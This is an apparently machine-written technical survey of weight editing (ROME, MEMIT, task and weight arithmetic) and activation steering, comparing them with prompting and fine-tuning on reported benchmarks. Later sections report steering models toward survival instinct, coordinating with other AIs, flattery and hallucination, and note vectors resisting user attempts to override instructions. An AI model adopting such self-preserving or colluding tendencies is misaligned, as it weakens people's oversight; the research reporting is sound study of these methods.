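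Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The paper concludes that MLP blocks in the middle layers look up a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

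Causal tracing shows which activations matter, but the layer it identifies isn't necessarily the best one to edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found no correlation between where tracing locates a fact and where edits succeed.

### Writing one fact

ROME computes the key k* by placing short random texts before the subject and averaging the down-projection's inputs at the subject's last token. It searches for v*, the value that makes the model name the new object, while penalising changes to the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a". The penalty is meant to keep the model describing the Space Needle as a tower after an edit places it in Paris.

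With W as the original matrix, the edited matrix is

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys k from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it shows which directions are most common among the existing keys. Of all the matrices that map k* exactly to v*, W' gives the smallest squared error on the existing keys. The update can change every entry of W, but it changes the output only along Λ.

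Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, W has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 2), and C is the identity matrix. The subject's key is (1, 0), so the current output is (3, 0). If the new value is (0, 4), then Λ = (0, 4) − (3, 0) = (−3, 4). The update matrix has the rows (−3, 0) and (4, 0), so W' has the rows (0, 0) and (4, 2). W' maps the key (1, 0) to the new value (0, 4).

C matters when the subject's key shares a direction with many existing keys. Suppose k* is (1, 1), and C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal because existing keys lie mostly along the first coordinate. Then C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1). An input of (1, 0) gets 20% of the change that k* gets, and (0, 1) gets 80%. Without C, each would get 50%. The formula therefore shifts side effects toward directions that are rare in ordinary text.

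### Why an edit is selective

For any other key k, the edit changes the output by s(k) × (v* − Wk*), where

s(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The share s(k) is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that is perpendicular to it after the adjustment for C. A steering vector added to the same output has a share of 1 for every input. The table compares the edit and the steering vector in the first example.

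| Input | Original output | After the edit | With the vector (−3, 4) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a similar key | (2.4, 1.2) | (0, 4.4) | (−0.6, 5.2) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated key | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (−3, 6) |

Edits therefore suit single facts. Changing the capital a model gives for one country shouldn't change its answers for the others, but a fixed vector added to every input would push all those answers the same way. An edit for a general tendency such as politeness would need a key that resembles the activations on nearly every text, which would make the edit close to a steering vector. The division isn't strict, because researchers can restrict a vector to chosen tokens. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) includes a method, SAKE, that edits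 facts by steering activations.

A large test of ROME showed this selectivity. The researchers built a dataset of false facts, CounterFact, and wrote 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL, using a fresh copy of the model for each. After the edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. When they asked about other subjects that share the true answer, the model preferred the truth in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also wrote in the false facts, but the figure for other subjects fell to 40.4%.

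One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, which shows that the edit affected more than the wording of the inserted sentence. The field it gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. Fifteen volunteers also judged text from the model edited with ROME to be more consistent with the inserted facts than text from a constrained form of fine-tuning, though somewhat less fluent.

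### Thousands of facts at once

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME from single facts to large batches. For each fact, MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find a vector δ that, when added to the residual stream at the subject's last token, makes the frozen model name the new object. This δ is a steering vector trained for one fact.

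MEMIT then changes the weights so that the model produces roughly δ by itself whenever it reads the subject. It spreads the work over several MLP blocks, at layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. The first of these six layers supplies a sixth of the required change. MEMIT then recomputes the activations, the next layer supplies a fifth of what is still missing, and so on up to layer 8. The update to each matrix is

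Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K are the new keys, and the columns of R are the changes this layer should make to their outputs. C₀ corresponds to C in ROME, multiplied by a number that sets how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones. ROME makes the new key give exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT allows some error on new facts to protect old ones. In the example with the key (1, 0), if C₀ is the identity matrix, MEMIT makes only half the requested change, moving the output from (3, 0) to (1.5, 2).

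Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J. The new answer was then more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% of reworded prompts. For other subjects, the true answer was more probable in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before the edits. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures, which is no better than chance. It had worked well for 10 edits but had begun to degrade by 32. MEMIT took 7.4 hours for the whole batch, mostly because the program computed the vectors one after another.

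### Failures on ordinary questions

These scores require only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. Other common tests supply the correct earlier tokens while the model writes its answer, then cut the answer off at the right length. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 ordinary questions, tried to correct a model's wrong answers by editing it, and let the edited model write freely. On the 12,715 questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

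ROME and MEMIT scored above the average, at 58.5% and 55.2%. Two methods that store edits in added modules lowered the average by scoring 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME and MEMIT still failed on more than four questions in ten, even though each edit was the only change to the model.

In many of the failures, the edited model gave the right answer and then went wrong. Llama 3 8B edited with ROME was correct 95.4% of the time when the researchers cut its answers off at the length of the expected answer, but only 47.8% of the time when it generated text until it stopped on its own. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, because the edit had stored the name but also disturbed the text that followed it.

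Rewording a prompt can weaken an edit's effect because the formula depends on the key, which changes with the wording. He and colleagues compared the keys for original and reworded prompts in GPT-J. The cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. If C were the identity matrix and the keys had equal lengths, a reworded prompt would receive about 80% of the edit at layer 5 and about half at layer 25. In one of their tests, the model still gave the edited fact for reworded prompts 92.5% of the time after an edit at layer 5, but only 31.7% of the time after an edit at layer 20.

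Questions that combine the edited fact with another one are harder still. If an edit changes a model's stored facts so that the Eiffel Tower is the tallest building in the world, the model should answer "France" when asked which country the tallest building is in. He and colleagues found that after an edit at layer 5, GPT-J answered such two-step questions correctly 16.1% of the time on average. Accuracy was 28.3% when the edited fact was needed for the first step and 3.9% when it was needed for the second.

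The order of the layers is part of the explanation. When a model answers without writing out its reasoning, the layers that supply the first fact must come before those that supply the second. An edit at layer 5 is early enough for the first step but often too early for the second. At layer 20 the pattern reversed, with 3.3% for the first step and 10.0% for the second. The same fact can be either step, so no single layer suits both.

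He and colleagues therefore wrote each fact into six layers. Accuracy on two-step questions rose to 31.6%, but the model preferred the truth for other subjects only 17.0% of the time, down from 76.3%, and its text became repetitive. The prompts in these experiments discouraged written reasoning. A model that writes out its steps could state the edited fact first and then look up the second fact normally, so two-step questions may be less of a problem in practice.

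Newer methods still often fail to update implied facts. *SUIT* (2025) tested three editors on 100 edits about well-known subjects. On questions about logical consequences of the edit, MEMIT scored 18.8%, AlphaEdit 21.0% and the paper's own method 25.7%. AlphaEdit is a version of MEMIT that tries to confine its updates to directions existing keys don't use. This can protect other facts, but it doesn't update the facts that should change with the edit.

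The old fact also remains in the model. In 46% of He and colleagues' cases, the original answer was still among the ten most probable tokens after the edit. They suggest that ROME adds a stronger competing signal rather than overwriting the old association. This would also explain why edited models sometimes answered a two-step question with the intermediate fact, such as "Eiffel Tower" when asked for the country.

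### Collapse after many edits

A single ROME edit can occasionally wreck a model, according to earlier work that He and colleagues review. A long series of edits did so reliably in Yang and colleagues' tests. They made 1,000 edits one after another in each of three models and then tested every edit. ROME's success rate was 0.1% in every model, and MEMIT's was never above 0.2%. The models also lost nearly all their correct answers to unrelated questions. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but its success rate was still below 30%.

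*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) divides the decline into two phases, in which the model first slowly forgets earlier edits and other facts, then suddenly stops working. The formula explains the gradual phase. ROME computes C once, from the original model, so C contains nothing about the keys of earlier edits, and the next edit does not protect them. In the two-number example, a later edit to the subject with the key (0.8, 0.6) would also give the first subject 80% of the new change.

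The sudden loss of ability after repeated edits seems to come from damage to the weight matrices as a whole. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that repeated edits distort the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most, which the model needs for its general abilities. Filtering out the parts of each update that interfere with those directions kept models working through many more edits.

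Collapse is therefore a problem with particular formulas, not with weight editing in general. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), editors that did not account for earlier edits damaged a model's language understanding within a few hundred edits. Editors that did account for them lasted for thousands, although in one such version of MEMIT the weights grew sharply and accuracy dropped at around 6,000 edits. Editors designed to give the same result as making all the edits in one large batch remained stable after 10,000. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports stability over about a million edits. Its method rescales each update using running averages from earlier ones, which limits the size of the updates and keeps them nearly perpendicular to each other. However, stability alone doesn't solve the problem of implied facts.

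### Adding differences between models

Another way to edit weights starts with ordinary fine-tuning and then does arithmetic on the results. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) introduced this as task arithmetic in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. If θ stands for the original weights and θ_task for the weights after fine-tuning on a task, the task vector is

τ = θ_task − θ.

Adding the task vector τ, scaled by α, to the original model's weights gives the model more or less of the ability, depending on α, and subtracting it can remove a behaviour. The task vector has one entry for each weight that changed, so it can have millions of times as many entries as a steering vector.

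A task vector contains everything the model learned from the training data, including its format and subject matter. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, try to isolate one behaviour by fine-tuning the model twice, once towards the behaviour and once towards its opposite. The direction they add or subtract is

w = (θ₊ − θ) − (θ₋ − θ) = θ₊ − θ₋.

Subtracting one fine-tuning's weight change from another's is the weight-space counterpart of computing a difference-in-means vector. Suppose a toy model has two weights, the first controlling flattery and the second controlling the length of answers. If training on flattering answers changes the weights by (2, 3) and training on blunt answers changes them by (−2, 3), the difference is (4, 0). The change in length cancels because it was the same in both cases.

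Fierro and Roger found that contrastive weight steering often generalised further than activation steering. On questions unlike the training data, it gave stronger control over flattery before the model's general abilities suffered. They could also use it to reduce flattery that a model had picked up while learning another task, while keeping most of what the model had learned about that task. Weight steering may generalise better because a weight difference ΔW adds ΔWh to a matrix's output for input h, so the shift can differ between inputs where the behaviour calls for different words. However, it needs two training runs for each behaviour, whereas a difference-in-means vector needs none.

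### Writing a steering direction into the weights

A fixed steering vector can go into the model file as a bias, but a direction can also guide a change to the weight matrices themselves. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, do this for brevity. They compute a difference-in-means direction d between prompts for short and long answers, scale it to length one, and replace each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

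W' = W + a·ddᵀW.

An output o then becomes o + a(d · o)d. If d is (0, 1) and a is 0.5, the output (3, 2) becomes (3, 3), but (3, 0) doesn't change. The edit only amplifies the output's existing component along d, so it can't introduce a feature that is absent. A steering vector adds the same amount regardless of o, so it can introduce one.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, choose a separate strength for each attention head and each hidden unit of the MLP blocks. A component with the matrix W and the steering direction v receives the rank-one update

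ΔW = λ v̂k̂ᵀ,

where v̂ is v scaled to length one and k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length one. With this choice of k̂, the edit is strongest on inputs for which the component already pushes hard along v or against it. The strength λ depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / c.

The threshold t excludes weakly related components from editing, and c limits the size of the edits. With t = 0.2 and c = 0.3, a component with g = 0.5 gets a strength of 1, one with g = −0.3 gets −0.33, and one with g = 0.1 gets no edit. A negative strength weakens a component that works against the behaviour.

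At equal accuracy on unrelated tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best of three activation steering methods by 9.8% on truthfulness and by 12.2% on shortening reasoning. It also strengthened refusals of harmful requests with less loss of general ability. The comparison may favour the edits somewhat, because Sun and colleagues tuned three settings for their own method, while two of the three steering methods used one fixed layer, a third of the way through the model. The edits for truthfulness were mainly in a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over MLP units in many layers. This could explain why the single-layer methods barely shortened the reasoning.

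Instead of computing the edit, an engineer can train the weights until the activations point the right way. This is representation tuning. Its loss depends on the cosine similarity between the activation h and the chosen direction v, for example

L = 1 − cos(h, v),

and the program minimises it by adjusting weights, not by adding v. In a test on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, tuning towards and away from an honesty direction affected answers to morally ambiguous questions more than adding the vector did. On simple true-or-false statements, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Pushing the loss too low produced nonsense, much like steering too strongly.

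Both methods start from a single direction. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, let the direction itself depend on the activation x. They train a classifier that scores x for the presence of a concept with a quadratic function,

f(x) = xᵀAx + w · x + b,

and steer x in the direction that raises the score fastest, which is 2Ax + w. The steered activation is

x' = x + α(2Ax + w) = (I + 2αA)x + αw.

The steered result, (I + 2αA)x + αw, is a matrix times x plus a constant. If x is the output of a layer with weight matrix W and no bias, an engineer can replace W with (I + 2αA)W and add αw as a bias. The model then gives exactly the steered result with no extra work at run time. Zhu and Khalili prove that quadratic functions are the most complex smooth scores for which this is possible.

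An example with a single number shows what the method gains. Suppose activations with the trait have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and those without it have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. If both groups follow normal distributions, the best quadratic score gives the push

(2 − x)/1 − (0 − x)/4.

The push is 2 at x = 0, 0.5 at x = 2, and −0.25 at x = 3, where it moves the activation back towards the group with the trait. If both groups had a variance of 1, the push would be 2 at every x, as in ordinary steering with a fixed vector.

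On a test of common misconceptions, the quadratic method raised Llama 2 7B's combined score for truthful and informative answers to 20.4%, compared with 18.8% for a difference-in-means vector. When Zhu and Khalili averaged the quadratic method's directions and added the average as a fixed vector, the score fell to 13.5%, so the gain came from adapting to the input. The model's perplexity on other text was worse with the quadratic method, at about 11 compared with 9 for the difference-in-means vector. In Gemma 3 12B the gain was larger, from 16.4% to 20.7%, and perplexity was slightly lower.

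The exact conversion works for the output of a single matrix, such as one in an attention head, but not for the whole residual stream. Multiplying the stream by I + 2αA would also change the part that the skip connection carries past the layer, and that path has no matrix to edit. Steering the stream this way therefore requires an extra calculation at every token.

### What later fine-tuning does to the edit

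Removing a hook removes a steering vector, but a change to the weights stays in the file when someone trains the model further. Glass and colleagues tested whether such a change still works after that training. They added the brevity direction to the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained all the weights on general data, using either example answers or reinforcement learning with rewards from a model of human preferences. The table gives the average number of tokens in answers to requests for a brief summary.

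| Model | Original | After the edit | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

The edit kept its effect in all five models under reinforcement learning. After the same training, unedited models averaged 95.9 tokens and edited ones 59.4, so the training did not cause the brevity. When the models were instead trained on examples, the three Llama models stayed brief, Qwen lost most of the effect, and SOLAR lost all of it. Glass and colleagues report no matching control for brevity for this training, so the examples may have shortened the Llama models' answers. Changes affecting safeguards also persisted under reinforcement learning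 but lost much of their effect when the training examples opposed them.

Even where the behaviour returned, almost all of the edit was still in the weights. If E is the change made by the edit and U is the change made by later training, the fraction of the edit that training reversed is −(U · E)/‖E‖², with both matrices treated as vectors. This fraction was at most 0.79% in any run and 0.09% on average. Training can change the weights a lot and still reverse little of the edit. For example, if E is (2, 0) and U is (−0.01, 1), U is about half as long as E but reverses only 0.5% of it.

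Some of this is expected, because in a space of millions of weights almost any two changes are nearly perpendicular. But training changed the weights along d, the edited direction, 2.9 times as much as along random directions, mostly in ways that did not undo the edit. Glass and colleagues think the models developed other routes to the old behaviour, but did not trace any. An engineer who finds the edit intact in the weights therefore still has to test how the model behaves.

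## Strength, side effects and reliability compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Stronger steering usually produces more of the target behaviour, but it also makes the text less coherent and relevant. On some prompts, a vector has little effect, and on others it has the opposite of the intended effect. Prompting and fine-tuning have side effects too, so we can only judge steering by comparing it with them.

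### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues measure the wanted and unwanted parts of the change separately. For each prompt they choose two matched answers, A₊ with the target concept and A₋ with its opposite. If the prompt asks for a short restaurant review, A₊ might praise the food and A₋ condemn it. They assume that each answer's probability is a product of u, the probability that the model does the task properly, and a term for the direction in which it leans:

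P(A₊) = u × p

P(A₋) = u × (1 − p)

Dividing one equation by the other removes u, and adding them removes p. This gives two scores:

preference log-odds = ln(P(A₊) / P(A₋))

utility log-odds = ln(u / (1 − u)), where u = P(A₊) + P(A₋)

The table works these out for one pair of reviews with made-up probabilities.

| Steering | P(A₊) | P(A₋) | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.06 | −1.10 | −2.44 |
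| Moderate | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1.10 | −2.44 |
| Strong | 0.009 | 0.001 | 2.20 | −4.60 |

Without steering, criticism is more likely than praise. Moderate steering reverses this without lowering the combined probability of the two reviews. Strong steering makes praise nine times as likely as criticism, but lowers the combined probability from 8% to 1%.

The utility score counts only these two answers as successes. If steering moved probability from "The food was excellent" to "The meal was superb", the score would fall even though the review was just as good.

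Xu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on psychopathic tendencies, power-seeking and ten everyday concepts. They varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA updates and unrestricted changes to one down-projection, and all three produced curves of much the same shape. Preference log-odds rose almost linearly at low strengths, then flattened. Utility peaked near zero strength and fell in both directions before levelling off. Scaling up a LoRA update or a steering vector therefore involves a similar trade-off between preference and utility.

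### Do strong vectors leave familiar territory?

Xu and colleagues propose an explanation. During training, a model's activations stay close to a limited region, which they call a manifold, and the later layers learn to process only activations from around there. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which sooner or later leaves this region. They describe the damage with a validity factor D, which is at most 1:

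D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)⁻ⁿ

Here α₀ is the strength at which the line meets the region again, and L and n set how quickly validity falls beyond it. Preference and utility then follow

preference = (aα + c) × D(α) + b

utility = c′ × D(α) + b′,

where a measures how well the steering vector lines up with the preference, and the other letters are constants. Only preference has a term that grows with α. The table uses α₀ = 0, L = 4, n = ½, a = 1 and c′ = 4, with the other constants at zero.

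| Strength α | Validity D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 3.58 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.94 | 0.97 |

Doubling the strength from 4 to 8 raises preference by only 0.15 and lowers utility by 0.82. With n = 1, preference would peak at α = 2 and then fall.

The formulas fit the measured curves closely, with an R² above 0.95 in most settings (1 is a perfect fit). But D has separate constants for positive and negative strengths, so the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, enough to fit many smooth curves. The fit also doesn't measure how far any activation has moved from the region.

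Ordinary normalisation could produce the same shape. Suppose v has length one and is perpendicular to h. Dividing h + αv by its length leaves a component along v of α / √(‖h‖² + α²). As α grows, this component rises and then flattens, while the rest of the activation shrinks. This is the formula above with α₀ = 0, n = ½ and L = ‖h‖². The off-manifold explanation is a reasonable hypothesis that fits the curves, but the curves don't distinguish it from normalisation.

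### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering on one benchmark

The largest direct comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which covers 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. The researchers used these 144 examples to compute or train each intervention. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

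The researchers tested each method on ten everyday instructions per concept, using five to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and the other five for the score. A language model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a 0 on any of them makes it 0, while marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

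| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The figures are averages over the two layers, and the one for full fine-tuning covers only 20 concepts. LoReFT learns a low-rank change to the activations of the prompt's tokens. ReFT-r1, which the paper introduces, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to produce it, then adds that direction like any other steering vector.

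Prompting clearly performed best in the larger model. The benchmark suits prompting because every concept has a short description that fits into an instruction. Many of the concepts are also shallow, such as particular words, because they come from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features.

Difference-in-means vectors were among the best methods for detecting concepts. They gave a text with the concept a higher score than a text without it about 94% of the time. But they scored low on steering, which shows again that a direction can detect a concept well and still be poor at producing it. With every steering method, the answers followed the instruction less well as the strength increased.

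The trained vector scored near zero because of how it was trained. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors with the same next-token loss, but varied the steering strength at random during training and searched more widely for good settings. The average score rose to 0.62 in the 2B model and 0.68 in the 9B model.

Their main proposal is a new objective called RePS. For each prompt it compares an answer that contains the concept, y_c, with an ordinary answer y. With the vector added, training tries to increase

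(β / |y_c|) log p(y_c) − (1 / |y|) log p(y),

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The weight β is larger when the original model considers the answer with the concept unlikely. A second term removes the vector's direction from the activations and trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer. The same vector can therefore promote a concept or suppress it.

| Model | Prompting | Vector, next-token loss | Vector, RePS | Rank-4 LoRA, RePS |
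|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.07 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.55 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 0.98 |

In the three larger models, vectors overtook LoRA, but prompting still scored highest. Wu, Yu and colleagues say that a more thorough search for settings might have helped LoRA. The two Gemma 3 models were tested on different data and wrote longer answers, so their scores aren't comparable with those of the Gemma 2 models.

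Prompting was also better at suppressing a concept under normal conditions, scoring 1.26 in the 27B model compared with 1.03 for the vector. The vector did better when users told the model to ignore its instructions. In a separate test of 20 rules in the same model, a suppressing instruction placed before the user's message scored 0.28 and the vector scored 0.73. Larger models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's, and a vector adds no text for the attacker to contradict.

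Two papers from 2026 moved other methods up the ranking. In one of them, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervised data to select and label sparse autoencoder features, and came close to the benchmark's LoRA score. Poorly chosen features therefore explain much of the sparse autoencoders' low score in the original table.

Xu and colleagues introduced SPLIT, which trains on both answers of each pair to protect utility. It also adds a penalty whenever the preference log-odds fall below a chosen margin. They applied SPLIT to three kinds of intervention and scored them on ten of the benchmark's concepts.

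| Intervention | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Vector, SPLIT | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| LoRA, SPLIT | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Change to one down-projection, SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.43 |

When trained with the same objective, a vector did as well as LoRA. On the questions about psychopathic tendencies, difference-in-means vectors were barely better than no steering (53% and 55%, against 50%), while vectors trained with SPLIT reached 98% or more. For including a concept in an answer, how researchers obtain the vector seems to matter more than the fact that it is constant. However, this comparison covers only ten concepts and doesn't include prompting.

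A steering vector takes less memory than a prompt, but a short prompt adds so little memory and computation that the difference rarely settles which to use. Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, calculates that in a 4,096-token conversation, a 100-token prompt uses about 2.5% of the memory for stored keys and values and adds 0.06% to the computation. A vector needs memory equal to about 0.02% of the total for stored keys and values.

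### Steering on top of prompts and fine-tuning

An engineer can also combine the methods. Panickssery and colleagues used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) to ask the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for a behaviour, and also added a difference-in-means vector for that behaviour. The table gives the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, averaged over 50 multiple-choice questions.

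| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt | Vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Accepting correction | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Flattery | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

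Combining the vector with the prompt worked best for five of the seven behaviours. For refusal, adding the vector slightly reduced the prompt's effect, and the flattery vector made flattery a little less likely with or without the prompt.

The vectors did much better against prompts here than in AxBench, probably in part because the researchers computed them from multiple-choice questions in the same format as the test. They also tried only a limited number of prompts and acknowledge that better ones might exist.

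They then compared the vectors with fine-tuning in the 7-billion-parameter model. Both methods used the same multiple-choice questions. For this comparison, the model answered in its own words and GPT-4 rated the behaviour out of 10. Fine-tuning alone raised the score more than the vector alone for five of the seven behaviours. For survival instinct, fine-tuning raised the score from 4.75 to 8.86, while the vector raised it to 5.66.

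For three behaviours, the vector pushed the fine-tuned model further in both directions. For example, after fine-tuning towards immediate rewards, adding the vector raised the score from 3.50 to 6.16. For refusal, the vector lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 5.34 to 4.42. Fine-tuning failed in one case, where training on flattering choices reduced flattery in written answers from 0.58 to zero.

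Researchers disagreed about whether these results show a real advantage for steering or only reflect a weak form of fine-tuning. One argument for a real advantage is that a model stops learning from training on single letters once it gives the right letter a probability near 1. The activations for the two letters still differ, so subtracting one from the other gives a usable vector.

The main objection is that training on letters is a poor way to change written answers. Fine-tuning on full answers, or with a loss that compares the two choices, might give the same benefit. The original model also scored only 0.58 out of 10 for flattery, which left little room to improve. Panickssery and colleagues say they did not optimise the learning rate, the number of passes or the loss, and that better fine-tuning could leave less for the vector to add.

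A later experiment favours steering but doesn't settle the dispute. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) builds vectors automatically from a model's own mistakes, for example by subtracting its activations on the wrong answers it chose from those on the correct ones. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the vectors raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for supervised fine-tuning. Adding vectors to the fine-tuned model raised its accuracy by a further 27 points. But the fine-tuned model came from another research group, and a better fine-tuning run might have narrowed the gap.

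Across 18 tasks and three models, Cui and Chen's vectors improved answers about social bias, morality, truthfulness and flattery. On knowledge and reasoning tests, they consistently helped only one model. This limit may apply only to vectors computed by subtraction, since vectors trained by reinforcement learning have produced large gains in mathematics.

Steering can also lower scores on unrelated questions. Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with each question reduced to two choices. The unsteered 13B model gave the correct choice an average probability of 0.63, and steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. Guessing would give 0.50, so the worst vector removed nearly half of the model's margin above that, though the researchers describe the effect as small.

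### Prompts that resist or reverse the vector

A steering vector's average effect can hide prompts on which it has the opposite effect. If steering raises the probability of a behaviour by 20 percentage points on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 10 points on the other 30%, the average is still a gain of 11 points.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that a steering vector's effect varied greatly between inputs. For some concepts, much of the variation came from spurious biases. For instance, if option A shows the behaviour in most of the examples, a vector could promote the letter A as well as the behaviour.

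The vectors often worked after a reasonable change to the prompt, but for several concepts they did not. They transferred somewhat better when the model already behaved similarly under the original and changed prompts. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) says that later studies also reported high variance and reversed effects.

Ostermann and colleagues, by contrast, rate difference-based steering as reliable and prompting as mixed. Their ratings summarise what papers commonly demonstrate under standard settings, so they may miss failures on individual inputs. Ostermann and colleagues also note that few studies compare steering directly with fine-tuning.

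The examples used to build a steering vector can help predict whether it will fail. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that steering works better when the differences between the two examples in each pair point in similar directions, as measured by the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector.

In the earlier toy example, the concert pair differed by (4, 0, −1) and the lunch pair by (4, −1, 1). Both differences have a cosine of about 0.96 with their average, so one vector suits both. If the differences had been (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), their average would have been a compromise between two separate directions, with a cosine of only 0.71 with each.

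Steering also works better when activations with the trait are clearly separated from those without it. A researcher can check both properties before steering, but they predict success only on average, so steering can still fail on an individual prompt.

### What happens in longer text

Most of these reliability tests use multiple-choice questions, where the model has little chance to repeat itself or invent facts. Braun and colleagues instead steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarized chats, news stories and scientific papers. They used difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity.

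Steering worked well for topic, sentiment and readability. It hardly changed toxicity until it was strong enough to ruin the text, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid toxic language. Steering towards toxicity also made summaries more negative, a side effect that matters when combining several vectors.

At high strengths, models invented facts that fitted the vector, such as happy events that were not in the original article. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. Fluency scores alone can miss the invented facts, because a false summary may still read well. Larger models tolerated stronger steering before their text deteriorated.

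Prompting hardly affected quality but gave weaker control than steering in small models. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, asking for an optimistic summary raised the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.27. A steering vector raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, prompting and steering gave similar control.

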